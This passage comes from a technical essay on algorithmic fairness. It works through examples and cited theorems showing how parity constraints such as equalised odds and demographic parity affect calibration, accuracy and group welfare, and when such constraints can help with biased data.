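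A developer can still compare models without knowing how large the noise is. With squared error, the noise is the same for any two models that use the same variables, so it cancels when the developer subtracts one model's gap from the other's. Any remaining difference is due to bias or variance. This comparison can show that one model performs worse for a group than it needs to, but not that the better model is the best possible.

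A gap is at least partly reducible if a new model, more records or an additional measurement narrows it without harming either group. If none of them does, the cause may be noise, but it may also be that nobody has tried the right model or variable. A hospital that calls such a gap irreducible may stop looking for ways to narrow it.

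## Theory: how enforcing parity lowers fit and calibration

Suppose a clinic knows every patient's true risk, given the recorded variables and the patient's group. It treats people whose risk is at or above a threshold *t*, which means that it counts each needless treatment as *t*/(1 − *t*) of a useful one. Treating a person with risk *p* is then worth, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*).

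The expected net benefit of treating a person with risk *p* is positive when *p* is above the threshold *t* and negative when it is below, so each group's total benefit is highest when the clinic treats exactly the people above the threshold. If a parity constraint makes the clinic skip somebody above the threshold or treat somebody below it, that person's group loses and no other group gains.

*Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) applies this reasoning to health care. A fairness constraint may move the threshold away from the one that suits the treatment and the patients' preferences. It may miscalibrate the scores, which has the same effect if the clinic doesn't adjust its threshold. Or it may make the model fit worse.

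The argument assumes that recorded outcomes are equally accurate in every group, that a false alarm does the same relative harm in every group, and that the clinic has room to treat everyone above the threshold. It also assumes that the model gives the true risks, which no real model does. Under these assumptions, a constraint cannot help any group. The parity criterion determines which groups it harms and by how much.

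### Equal error rates

To satisfy equalised odds, a clinic needs one pair of error rates that it can reach in every group. Hardt and colleagues describe the pairs reachable in a group as the area between its ROC curve, with any dents bridged by straight lines, and the diagonal that represents random decisions. The clinic can reach any point on a straight line between two points of the curve by choosing at random between two thresholds. Equalised odds confines every group to the area that all of them share. The upper edge of that area is the lowest of the groups' curves at each false positive rate.

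In the screening example, the test is more informative in group A than in group B, and B's curve is lower everywhere, so the shared area is B's area. At a threshold of 30%, the clinic would normally flag the high-risk class in both groups, where the risk is 64% in A and 32% in B. Under equalised odds, its best option is to keep B's rates and impose them on A.

| | Group A, no constraint | Group A, equalised odds | Group B, either way |
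|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Cases found | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| False alarms | 90 | 170 | 170 |

To match group B's error rates, the clinic has to flag a random 45% of the people in group A with a 64% risk and a random 18% of those with a 5.3% risk. It still flags 250 people in group A but finds half as many cases. Group A is worse off and nothing changes for group B, so this is levelling down in the narrow sense.

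Raising the threshold slightly, to 35%, makes the outcome worse. The clinic then accepts at most 1.9 false alarms for each case found, but any pair of rates that both groups can reach produces at least 2.1. The best rule that satisfies equalised odds is therefore to flag nobody, so the clinic misses all 160 cases in group A that it would have found without the constraint.

Equal opportunity does not constrain false positive rates, so it reduces performance less. At the 30% threshold, the least harmful way to equalise the true positive rates is to flag only a random half of group A's high-risk class, which finds 80 cases with 45 false alarms. Raising group B's rate to 0.80 would find 80 more cases there but cause 420 more false alarms. That is more than five false alarms per case, when the most that can be justified at a 30% threshold is 2.3.

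At a threshold of 20%, which allows four false alarms per case found, raising group B's true positive rate becomes the less harmful option. Group A is then unaffected. The model finds twice as many cases in group B, but the clinic considers the added false alarms too many for that gain. The threshold alone can therefore determine which group loses under equal opportunity.

Equalised odds can also harm both groups at once. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) describes the performance of scores adjusted this way as "no better and often worse" than that of the weakest group. It can be worse when the groups' ROC curves cross. Two more groups, C and D, each have 1,000 people, of whom 200 are cases. A test classes 180 people in C as high-risk, 100 of them cases, and 400 people in D, 160 of them cases. At the 30% threshold, the clinic flags the high-risk class in both groups. The best rule under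 equalised odds is at the point where the two curves cross.

| Group | Cases found, no constraint | False alarms, no constraint | Cases found, equalised odds | False alarms, equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 100 | 80 | 112 | 168 |
| D | 160 | 240 | 112 | 168 |

Both groups are worse off by the clinic's own standard. In Group C, the model catches 12 more cases but raises 88 more false alarms, about seven for each extra case caught. In Group D, it misses 48 more cases and avoids only 72 false alarms, or 1.5 for each extra case missed.

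Hardt and colleagues calculated what these criteria would cost a hypothetical lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They assumed that the lender profits from lending to people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. Its profit was highest with a separate threshold for each of four racial and ethnic groups. A single threshold for everyone kept 99.3% of that profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalised odds reduced profit because the lender had to classify everyone as poorly as the group for which the scores worked worst. In every group, people who would have repaid were also slightly less likely to get a loan under equalised odds than under equal opportunity.

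These limits also apply when developers change the training instead of the finished scores. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, consider every possible rule for turning the recorded variables, including group membership, into yes-or-no decisions. For fairness measures that compare an average across groups, such as the true positive rate, they find that the best compromises between fairness and the decision-maker's goals apply a separate threshold for each group to the true probabilities. This holds whether the developer intervenes before, during or after training. In one of their examples, a model trained under a fairness method ended up with group-specific thresholds even though it had no access to group membership.

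For some measures, such as the share of selected people who turn out to have the outcome, the best compromise can include an upper limit on the probability. The decision-maker then selects people with a lower chance of the outcome ahead of people with a higher one.

### Equalised odds against calibration

The clinic in these examples knew the true risks, and the constraint restricted only how it acted on them. When a developer applies equalised odds to the scores themselves, the scores no longer match the true risks.

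Kleinberg and colleagues prove this with a short calculation. Let *r* be the incidence in a group, *y* the average score of its members with the outcome, and *x* the average score of those without. If the scores are calibrated within the group, their overall average must equal the incidence:

*r* · *y* + (1 − *r*) · *x* = *r*

which rearranges to

*x* / (1 − *y*) = *r* / (1 − *r*).

Equalised odds at every threshold makes *x* and *y* the same in both groups. The left side is then equal across groups, so the right side must be too, which means the groups have equal incidence. The only exception is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, where the model predicts every outcome perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version. A score can nearly satisfy both conditions only if incidence is nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, so relaxing the constraint a little does not remove the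 conflict.

Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and the outcome occurs in 10% of one group and 20% of the other. In both groups, a model gives its high score to 40% of the people with the outcome and 10% of those without, and its low score to everyone else. It therefore satisfies equalised odds.

| Group | Cases with high score | Non-cases with high score | Risk at high score | Risk at low score |
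|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidence 10% | 40 | 90 | 31% | 6.9% |
| Incidence 20% | 80 | 80 | 50% | 14.3% |
| Both together | 120 | 170 | 41% | 10.5% |

The scores that fit the combined data best are 41% and 10.5%. They are correct for the population as a whole, but too high for everyone in the lower-incidence group and too low for everyone in the other. A doctor who treats at a threshold of 35% will treat people whose risk is only 31%, and one who treats at a threshold of 45% will leave people with a 50% risk untreated. Compared with the true risks, squared error rises by 0.0026 in the first group and 0.0024 in the second.

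The theorem guarantees only that at least one group's scores will be miscalibrated. A developer could use 31% and 6.9% as the scores for everybody, which would be correct for the lower-incidence group and badly wrong for the other. In the example, the scores are miscalibrated for both groups because minimising the average loss spreads the error between them. A doctor who knew each patient's group could look up the correct risk in the table, since the high and low scores still separate people as well as before. But using those corrected risks as the scores would violate equalised odds again.

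Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives a similar conflict for yes-or-no decisions. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. In any group, it is tied to the other rates by

false positive rate = *r*/(1 − *r*) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · true positive rate.

If two groups have the same PPV but different incidences, their false positive and true positive rates cannot both match. Chouldechova applied this to COMPAS, using the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Within two years, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended, so *r*/(1 − *r*) is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If PPV and true positive rates were equal, the false positive rate would have to be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. COMPAS had approximately equal PPV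 at the usual cut-offs, so some imbalance in its error rates was unavoidable. The developers could have removed it only by letting a high-risk label correspond to a different probability of reoffending in each group.

### Why ordinary training tends to calibrate groups

A constraint that conflicts with calibration does less damage if the unconstrained model was badly calibrated to begin with. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, show when it is not. They compare a model's expected loss with that of an ideal model that uses all the recorded variables and group membership. Calling the difference the excess loss, they prove that

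calibration gap ≤ 4 · √(excess loss / κ).

The calibration gap is the absolute calibration error, measured against the observed risk in each person's own group. The constant κ depends on the loss and is 1 for squared error. If the excess loss is 0.0001, for example, the average gap is at most four percentage points.

For a single group that makes up a share *w* of the population, the bound is 2 · √(excess loss / (*w* · κ)). With the same excess loss, a group that is 10% of the population could have a gap of up to 6.3 points. The bound is looser for small groups, which fairness methods are often meant to protect.

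For squared error, the excess loss comes from the bias and variance described earlier. Some of this bias arises when the recorded variables do not reveal a group membership that matters for the outcome. Unconstrained training reliably calibrates a group only when both bias and variance are small.

In the screening example, the model that uses the test result but not the group has an excess loss of 0.0085, which is the bias calculated earlier. Its calibration gap is 8 percentage points, while the bound is 37, so the bound can be very loose. However, Liu and colleagues construct cases in which no method of learning from the data could do substantially better.

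They prove an opposite result for equalised odds. Their measure of violation is the average difference between the mean score of people with a given outcome in one group and the mean score of everyone with that outcome. It satisfies

violation ≥ *C* · *Q* − 2 · √(excess loss / κ).

Here *Q* is the average difference between a group's incidence and the overall incidence, and *C* is the share of the variation in outcomes that even the ideal model cannot predict. A model with little excess loss must therefore violate equalised odds when incidence differs between groups and prediction is imperfect. For the two groups with incidences of 10% and 20%, *C* is 0.89 and *Q* is 0.05. The minimum violation for the ideal scores is then 4.4 percentage points, which is also their actual violation.

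The same inequality implies that under exact parity, when the violation is zero, the excess loss is at least κ · (*C* · *Q*/2)², or about 0.0005 in squared error for these groups. With the scores of 41% and 10.5%, squared error rose by about five times that amount. The bound applies to average loss, so it does not determine how the loss is divided between groups.

Liu and colleagues tested the theory with logistic regression on 48,842 people in the Adult income data. The scores were close to calibrated by sex and race, and only slightly less so when the model could not use those variables. They were also close to calibrated for most groups defined by age, education, working hours or combinations of race and sex. As the number of training records grew, the loss fell and the risks at a given score became more similar across groups, but the violation of equalised odds did not shrink. Restricting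 the model to fewer variables raised the loss and made the risks at a given score less similar. Liu and colleagues nevertheless think calibration is an adequate standard of fairness only where one would already trust unconstrained training to be fair.

### Matching the distribution of scores

Demographic parity conflicts with calibration more directly. The average calibrated score in each group equals that group's incidence, so when incidence differs between groups, their average scores must differ too.

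Take two groups of equal size whose true risks have the same spread but different averages, 10% and 20%. The best way to give both groups the same distribution of scores is to move each average to 15%. Everyone's score in the first group is then five percentage points too high, and everyone's in the second is five too low. Squared error rises by 0.05² = 0.0025 in both groups. At a treatment threshold of 12%, people in the first group with true risks between 7% and 12% are treated needlessly, and people in the second group with true risks between 12% and 17% go untreated.

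Two papers from 2020 independently prove that this is the best possible result and extend it to distributions of any shape: Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, and Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*. Both use optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. Let *f* be a person's true risk, *s* their group and π the share of the population in each group. The most accurate score that satisfies demographic parity is

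*g* = Σ over groups *s′* of π_*s′* · *Q*_*s′*(*F*_*s*(*f*)).

*F*_*s*(*f*) is the person's rank within their own group, as a fraction from 0 to 1, and *Q*_*s′* gives the risk at that rank in group *s′*. For example, a woman whose risk is higher than that of 80% of women gets a weighted average of the risks at the 80th percentile among women and among men.

The cost depends on how far apart the groups' distributions are. The squared Wasserstein distance, *W*², is the average squared difference between the risks at the same rank in two distributions. If μ_*s* is the distribution of true risks in group *s* and ν is the common distribution of the new scores, then

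rise in squared error = Σ over groups *s* of π_*s* · *W*²(μ_*s*, ν).

With two groups this simplifies to π₁ · π₂ · *W*²(μ₁, μ₂). In the example, *W* is 0.10 and each share is one half, which gives 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025.

Enforcing parity increases error more in the smaller group. Suppose the group with an average risk of 20% makes up only a tenth of the population. The common average is then 11%, so scores are one point too high in the majority and nine points too low in the minority. Squared error rises by 0.0001 in the majority and by 0.0081 in the minority, 81 times as much. The average over the whole population rises by only 0.0009, less than it would if the groups were equal in size. A developer who looked only at the overall figure would conclude that parity barely affected fit, although the model now gives a high-risk minority scores about half as large as they should be.

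When two groups' risks follow different distributions, the best score under demographic parity raises squared error in both. With three groups, one can be unaffected. For example, if three groups of equal size have the same spread and averages of 10%, 15% and 20%, the common average is 15% and the middle group's scores stay correct. Error always rises in at least one group, because a single distribution of scores cannot match two different distributions of risk. It cannot fall in any group, because the true risks already have the lowest expected error.

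These results assume squared error, true risks that vary continuously, and a model that may use group membership. Le Gouic and colleagues note that the formula applies to scores and not directly to the error rate of yes-or-no decisions. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) splits the lowest possible squared loss under demographic parity into the noise that no model can remove and the loss that parity adds.

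In the best case, enforcing parity worsens only calibration. The formula keeps people in the same order within their group, so the AUC within each group does not change. Recalibrating the scores separately for each group would restore the original risks and the original disparity.

Whether the lost accuracy matters depends on what the model predicts. Chzhen and colleagues give the example of market salaries, which may reflect discrimination, so departing from them may be the aim. By contrast, a stroke risk score that is five points too low does not reduce the patient's chance of a stroke.

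### Shrinking every score towards the average

Giving everyone the same score, as the 35%-for-everyone model did, satisfies any of these parity constraints. A developer would never choose such a model deliberately, but training with a strong penalty can gradually move towards it.

The forty hospital patients from the earlier example show how. The unconstrained model gives scores of 60% and 20%, and the overall incidence is 35%. Suppose the hospital retrains it with a penalty on differences in mean score, using squared error in place of log-loss, and that the model does not know which group a patient belongs to. The only way to bring the group means together is then to bring the two scores together. Let *k* be the fraction of each score's distance from 35% that remains after training. Shrinking the scores adds 0.0375 · (1 − *k*)² to the squared error, and the remaining penalty is λ · 0.005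 · *k*². The sum is smallest when

*k* = 1 / (1 + λ/7.5).

At a penalty weight of 7.5, *k* is one half and the scores are 47.5% and 27.5%. Squared error has risen by 0.011 in group 1 and by 0.008 in group 2. Decisions change earlier, once the penalty weight reaches 3.75. The lower score is then 25%, the threshold at which the nurse telephones a patient, so the nurse has to call all forty. The 25 extra calls reach five patients who will come back and 20 who won't. In both groups, that is four needless calls for each useful one, when the hospital had decided to accept three.

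Up to this point the model still ranks patients in the same order, and stretching the scores out again would restore both their calibration and the disparity. In the limit of a very large penalty weight, both scores become 35%, so the ranking is lost too.

Shrinkage achieves parity with a large loss of fit, and a model that uses group membership as an input can achieve it with a smaller one. The smallest possible losses for the same forty patients are as follows.

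| Does the model know the group? | What must be equal | Rise in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Mean scores | 0.0025 |
| Yes | Whole distribution of scores | 0.0100 |
| No | Mean scores | 0.0375 |

If group membership is an input, the model can equalize average scores by lowering every score in group 1 by five points and raising every score in group 2 by five. Matching the whole distribution reduces fit four times as much, because some patients with the same true risk must get different scores at random. Without group membership, the model can reach parity only by discarding all the information it has. Withholding group membership, which some developers regard as a fairness measure in itself, therefore makes the loss of fit from parity fifteen times as large here.

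Real models have many variables, some of which partly reveal the group, so they fall somewhere between these cases. The algebra shows that shrinkage harms every group when it happens, but doesn't show how often it happens. A later section describes shrinkage in a model for prescribing statins.

### Welfare

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, examine who loses under fairness constraints. They treat a positive decision, such as approval for a loan, as a good, and measure a group's welfare by how many of its members receive it. They use support vector machines, which draw a boundary between two classes, with a constraint that keeps the disparity between groups below a tolerance ε. Lowering ε makes the constraint stricter.

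Hu and Chen prove that any fairness constraint that allows some disparity can be tightened in a way that leaves neither group better off. They also prove that in some cases, tightening it leaves both groups worse off, with fewer loans for each. They demonstrate these effects on the Adult data. Always preferring the classifier with the smaller disparity therefore violates the Pareto principle, that one should not choose an option if another is better for everyone.

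Both results show only that some tightenings of the constraint can harm both groups, not that such harm is typical. Other tightenings can help a group, and the paper characterises the ranges of ε over which people gain, lose or see no change. The measure of welfare used in both results also suits some uses better than others. It counts a loan to somebody who will default as a gain, and would count a needless operation as one too.

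*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) considers policies with limited resources, such as a fixed number of hospital places. A policy is Pareto dominated if another feasible policy is at least as good by everybody's preferences and better by somebody's. People may disagree about how much weight each group deserves, but if they agree about whom it is worth treating and who within each group should come first, every policy that is not Pareto dominated uses a threshold within each group. The equalised-odds rule for group A in the screening example does not use a threshold, since it passes over people with a 64% risk and flags others with a 5.3% risk. Flagging the same number of people in order of risk would find twice as many cases.

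The guarantee that no group can gain from a constraint also fails when the budget is limited. Suppose the clinic can flag only 250 of the 2,000 people in groups A and B. To find the most cases, it would flag A's entire high-risk class and nobody in B, which finds 160 cases. Under equal opportunity, it would flag 83 people in A and 167 in B, finding 53 cases in each group. The total falls by a third, but group B is better off. Whether that is an improvement is a value judgment about how much weight to give cases in B.

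*Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) observes that maximising welfare under a fairness constraint can produce policies that are worse for both groups than other available policies. To avoid this, it proposes that the decision-maker first find, without any fairness constraint, the policies that cannot be improved for one group without making the other worse off, and then choose the fairest of those.

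## When a constraint can help: biased data, weak models and goals other than accuracy

The argument that a parity constraint cannot help any group depends on three assumptions: recorded outcomes are equally accurate in every group, the model gives the true risks, and the clinic can treat everyone above its threshold. When one of these assumptions fails, a constraint can leave a group better off.

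### Records that misrepresent one group

Suppose a company trains a model on past job applicants to predict who would do the job well. There are 2,700 applicants in group E and 900 in group F, and half of each group have strong CVs. In both groups, two-thirds of applicants with strong CVs would do the job well, and so would one-third of those with weak CVs. The company considers hiring an unsuitable applicant as bad as rejecting a suitable one, so it should shortlist exactly the applicants with strong CVs. However, its records contain only a third of the suitable applicants from group F, perhaps because the others took jobs elsewhere.

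| Group | CV | Applicants | Suitable | Applicants in the records | Suitable in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Strong | 1,350 | 900 (67%) | 1,350 | 900 (67%) |
| E | Weak | 1,350 | 450 (33%) | 1,350 | 450 (33%) |
| F | Strong | 450 | 300 (67%) | 250 | 100 (40%) |
| F | Weak | 450 | 150 (33%) | 350 | 50 (14%) |

In the records, most people in group F with strong CVs are unsuitable, so an unconstrained model rejects the whole group. Its true positive rate is 67% in group E and zero in group F. An equal opportunity constraint limits the company to rules that accept suitable people at the same rate in both groups.

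| Who gets shortlisted | Equal opportunity on the records? | Errors in the records | Errors among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong CVs in E only | No | 1,050 | 1,350 |
| Strong CVs in both groups | Yes | 1,100 | 1,200 |
| Nobody | Yes | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| Everybody | Yes | 1,800 | 1,800 |

The constraint raises the number of errors measured against the records by 50 but lowers the number of real errors by 150. All of the improvement is in group F, and group E is no worse off.

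Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that equal opportunity can undo a wide range of biases in this way. In their model, the best possible rule selects the same share of each group and is wrong equally often in each, with probability η. The disadvantaged group is a share *r* of the population. Its suitable members stay in the data with probability β_pos and its unsuitable members with probability β_neg. Somebody then mislabels each remaining suitable member as unsuitable with probability ν. With unlimited data, training under equal opportunity finds the best possible rule if

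(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*[(1 − η)β_pos(1 − 2ν) − ηβ_neg] > 0

and

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*[(1 − η)β_neg − ηβ_pos(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

The proof shows that the rule with the fewest recorded errors under the constraint is always one of three: the best possible rule, the rule that selects nobody, or the rule that selects everybody. The first inequality means that the best rule has fewer recorded errors than selecting nobody, and the second means that it has fewer than selecting everybody. In the example, *r* is ¼, η is ⅓, β_pos is ⅓, β_neg is 1 and ν is 0, so the left sides are 0.22 and 0.39. The accurate records for E help prevent the constrained rule from rejecting all of F, because it would then have to reject all of E too. With the other values unchanged, the first inequality would fail if F made up more than three-quarters of the applicants. If the disadvantaged group is at most a quarter of the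 population and η is below ⅓, both inequalities hold however severe the bias is.

Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, show that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. They also explain the recovery more simply. If a member of the disadvantaged group has a true probability *p* of being suitable, the records imply a probability of

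(1 − ν)*p* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*), where *c* = β_neg/β_pos.

In the example, this turns 67% into 40% and 33% into 14%. Every probability in F falls, but people stay in the same order, so a lower threshold for F corrects the decisions. Enforcing equal opportunity gives such a threshold.

Other criteria are less reliable. Suppose the company had kept all its records but managers had marked two-thirds of F's suitable applicants as failures. The correct rule, which is to select strong CVs, would then have a recorded false positive rate of 33% in E and 47% in F. Equalised odds would therefore exclude it, while equal opportunity would still recover it. Demographic parity excludes the correct rule when records are missing, because the rule selects 50% of the recorded applicants in E and 42% in F. Blum and Stangl reject demographic parity for this reason. But mislabelling removes nobody from the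 data, so the correct rule satisfies demographic parity in that case, and Sharma and Deshpande derive conditions under which demographic parity recovers it.

Giving more weight to F's recorded successes, until they make up the same share of F as successes do of E, corrects for missing records or mislabelling when only one is present, but can fail when both are. In an example from Blum and Stangl, a quarter of a group is suitable, but two-thirds of its unsuitable members are missing from the data and half of its suitable members are labelled unsuitable. Exactly a quarter of the group still appears suitable in the biased data, so the weights do not change and the wrong labels go uncorrected.

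### How well the recovery works

These theorems assume unlimited data. The simulations in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) measure how often a model trained on biased data under equalised odds makes the same decision as the best possible rule. The data met Blum and Stangl's conditions, with a minority of 20% and η = 0.4, and the model was a logistic regression with seven parameters. Averaged over different amounts of missing data, the model and the best rule agreed on 84% of decisions with 300 training records, 94% with 3,000 and 98% with 30,000. With 3,000 records, the unconstrained model came closer to the best rule whenever a fifth or less of the minority's positive records were missing.

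Violating the assumptions did more damage than having few records. When the best rule selected 80% of the majority and 50% of the minority, the constrained model agreed with it for only 42% of the minority, which is worse than tossing a coin. The constraint forced equal error rates on groups whose error rates differ under the correct rule. The model also recovered the best rule less well when outcomes were noisier in one group than in the other. Sharma and Deshpande add that recovery can fail when the same bias acts repeatedly, as it might if each year's decisions became the next year's training data.

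Even a full recovery applies only to decisions. The company can use the constraint to decide whom to shortlist in group F, but not to learn the true probabilities of 67% and 33%. A hospital that needs calibrated risk estimates would still have to correct the scores.

Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, consider data that describe each group correctly but contain the groups in the wrong proportions. For two groups, they compare unconstrained training with training that requires equal average loss. The constraint lowers the average loss in the real population only if the majority's share of that population is below

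(*L*_min − *L*_par) / (*L*_min − *L*_maj).

*L*_maj and *L*_min are the majority's and minority's losses without the constraint, and *L*_par is their common loss with it. If these are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.18, for example, the constraint lowers the average loss when the majority is less than 60% of the real population. Whatever the majority's share, the constraint raises its loss and lowers the minority's.

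They also construct a case in which a constraint makes predictions worse even though the best model for the real population satisfies it. For equalised odds, they prove that recovery is full if the best model satisfies the constraint and the overall incidence is the same in the training data and the real population.

To test this, Maity and colleagues divided the COMPAS defendants into four groups by sex and by whether they were white. On test data constructed to have equal numbers from each group, accuracy was 65.2% with a strict equalised-odds constraint and 63.4% with a loose one. On test data with the original proportions, accuracy was 66.0% with the strict constraint and 66.8% with the loose one. The test took re-arrest records as the truth, although policing may bias them.

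Biased training samples can reduce a model's performance by far more than a point or two of accuracy. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), unconstrained models lost 0.10 to 0.25 in AUC when they moved from skewed data to unbiased test data, because they had learned to rely on an attribute that was correlated with the outcome only in the training sample. The remedies tested included resampling and worst-group training, and their success depended heavily on how the researchers defined the subgroups. Evidence for parity penalties is weaker. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports little or no improvement from a fairness penalty on face photographs whose training labels the researchers had deliberately distorted.

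### Why the data cannot settle the question

The company cannot tell from its records that anybody is missing. It would have the same 600 records from group F if they were complete and only a quarter of the group were suitable. Shortlisting F's strong applicants would then produce 200 errors among 600 people, compared with 150 from rejecting everybody. So the same constraint, imposed on the same data, lowers F's true error rate from 50% to 33% if people are missing and raises it from 25% to 33% if the records are complete.

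Testing the model on records set aside from training does not reveal bias in the labels, because those records have the same bias. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes simulations in which researchers gradually increased this bias. The model stayed calibrated to the biased label for the affected group, but its predictions moved further from the true outcome.

Pfohl and colleagues show that an ideal model that uses each person's group remains valid on a biased sample if entry into the data depends only on the recorded variables or only on the group. If entry depends on the outcome as well as the group, as in Blum and Stangl's model, the same score can correspond to different true risks in different groups. Analysts cannot tell from the data which process produced them.

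The cost-based model that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019 had a related fault, because equally sick Black and white patients generated different costs. Cost data alone could not have revealed the problem. The researchers found it by comparing the model's scores with measures of patients' health, which showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

A parity constraint may have no effect on such a model. Suppose two groups each have 200 people in great need of care, of whom 160 in the first group and only 80 in the second go on to have high costs. Measured against cost, a model that predicts high costs perfectly has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups. It satisfies equalised odds and is perfectly calibrated, but it finds 80% of the people in need in the first group and 40% in the second. The direct remedy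 is to predict a better measure of need.

Collecting correct outcomes for even a small sample can be more informative than refining the constraint. In the image segmentation experiments, an audit against clean labels showed much more clearly whether bias was present and in which direction. But hospitals seldom have a clean record of need, which is often why they used cost instead.

### Models far from their best

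Even with accurate records, a constraint can improve a model that does not yet predict as well as the data allow. The forty hospital patients from the first section had true risks of 60% and 20%. Suppose an overfitted model gives them scores of 72.5% and 12.5%, one and a half times as far from the average of 35% as they should be. With a weight of 3.75, the penalty on differences in mean score cuts each score's distance from the average by a third, which happens to restore the true risks. Fit and calibration improve in both groups. A larger weight pulls the scores too close together, and fit and calibration start to worsen again.

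This is consistent with the theory, because the penalty improves the model by reducing variance, not by making the groups equal. Ordinary regularisation, which penalises extreme predictions without regard to groups, could have made the same correction. Researchers who compare a penalised model with a poorly tuned unconstrained one can therefore credit fairness with a gain that any regularisation would have produced. A later section describes a gain for Black patients in a hospital model trained with a demographic parity penalty.

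A constraint can also help if the model underfits. When a single rigid model has to serve two groups with different patterns, minimising average loss favours the larger group. A parity constraint can push the model towards the smaller group's pattern, which improves predictions for that group and worsens them for the larger one. Group proportions matter in the theorem by Maity and colleagues because the model has to make this compromise. Given enough data, a model flexible enough to fit both groups as well as possible would do so whatever their proportions, and equalising the groups' losses could only raise them. A gain for the smaller group under the constraint is therefore a sign that a better model could help it without harming anyone else.

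Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that when a model cannot tell which group a person belongs to, a parity method may reach its target by either raising or lowering performance for every group, with no guarantee of which.

### Equality as a goal in itself

The decision to use a constraint can depend on goals other than accuracy. When places are scarce, a constraint can help one group even if the model is perfect, as in the earlier example of the clinic that could flag only 250 people. A university may also value representation for its own sake, for example because it wants a profession to resemble the public it serves.

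Some researchers instead argue that the conflict with accuracy disappears if one measures accuracy against a fairer world. In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) imagine a world in which attributes such as race and sex have no direct or indirect effect on the outcome. Incidence is then the same in every group, and a good predictor can satisfy demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity at once. Leininger and colleagues transform real data to approximate this world, and report that stricter fairness constraints then did not reduce predictive performance in simulations or on American mortgage data.

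Their approach requires a value judgment that differences between groups are unjust and that decisions should disregard them. That may suit decisions about whom to admit or promote. But if discrimination has left a group with less income and more debt, its members still have to repay their loans in the actual world, and a patient whose high blood pressure results from injustice still needs treatment. Accuracy in the imagined world does not measure how well a model predicts these outcomes.

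Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that most uses of parity methods have no such goal. They draw on the levelling-down objection, an old argument in moral philosophy against valuing only equality. In one version, a lifeboat will sink unless one of its three passengers goes overboard. If equality were all that mattered, it would be better for all three to drown than for two to survive. Many philosophers find this absurd because an outcome can hardly be better if it is better for nobody. Most egalitarians avoid the objection by valuing welfare as well as equality. Theories that give priority to the worst off, or require that everyone have enough, also give no reason to harm one group without benefiting another.

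The objection applies to the lung-cancer example in the first section. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that levelling down can express contempt for the people who sought equality. After a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the Supreme Court upheld the closure in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). In another case, a school district denied a student entry to an honour society on grounds that included pregnancy. After she won a lawsuit, the district left the programme, so nobody could join. Both responses treated everyone equally but did not give the excluded people what they had asked for. American equality law has repeatedly allowed this, while the position in European Union law is more complicated.

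A strict egalitarian can reply that unequal error rates are unjust in themselves. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite Kuppler and colleagues, who see "no obvious reason" why some people should deserve more prediction errors than others. That is a reason to regret a gap in error rates, but it does not show that closing the gap justifies missing a cancer.

A stronger reply is that equality can justify some loss when an advantage is entrenched and resources are limited. If a college spends heavily on prestigious men's sports, it may be unable to afford the same for women, so fairness may require cutting the men's budget. The same argument applies to scarce university places or scans, but cutting the men's budget is levelling down only in a loose sense, since the money can go to women's sports.

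Levelling down can also be used temporarily to apply pressure. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state decided whether same-sex couples could marry. The legal scholar Deborah Brake defends the decision partly because the county meant it to be temporary and gay and lesbian residents understood it as support. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly make a model less accurate for the advantaged group, so nobody would want to deploy it until it worked acceptably for everyone. They doubt that routine use of fairness methods has this effect. Refusing to approve the model would apply the same pressure without exposing any patient to the degraded version.

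### Minimum performance levels

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum. A developer decides, for example, that the true positive rate must be at least *m* in every group, and then chooses a threshold for each group to

maximise accuracy, subject to rate_*g* ≥ *m* for every group *g*.

Lowering a rate that is already above *m* no longer helps satisfy the constraint. A group loses performance only if that is necessary to improve another group's performance.

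One demonstration used the Adult income data and set a minimum on the share of people in each group whom the model predicts to be high earners. As the minimum was raised, the women's rate increased until it reached the men's, and then both rose together. Demographic parity lowered both the men's rate and the accuracy of predictions about them. A minimum below the men's original rate gave women the same rate as parity did, without either loss for men. For a given gap between groups, minimum levels usually reduce overall accuracy more than a parity constraint does, because closing the gap only by raising the lower rate requires changing predictions the model is more confident about. The demonstration used training data, so it does not show how well the minimum would hold for new people.

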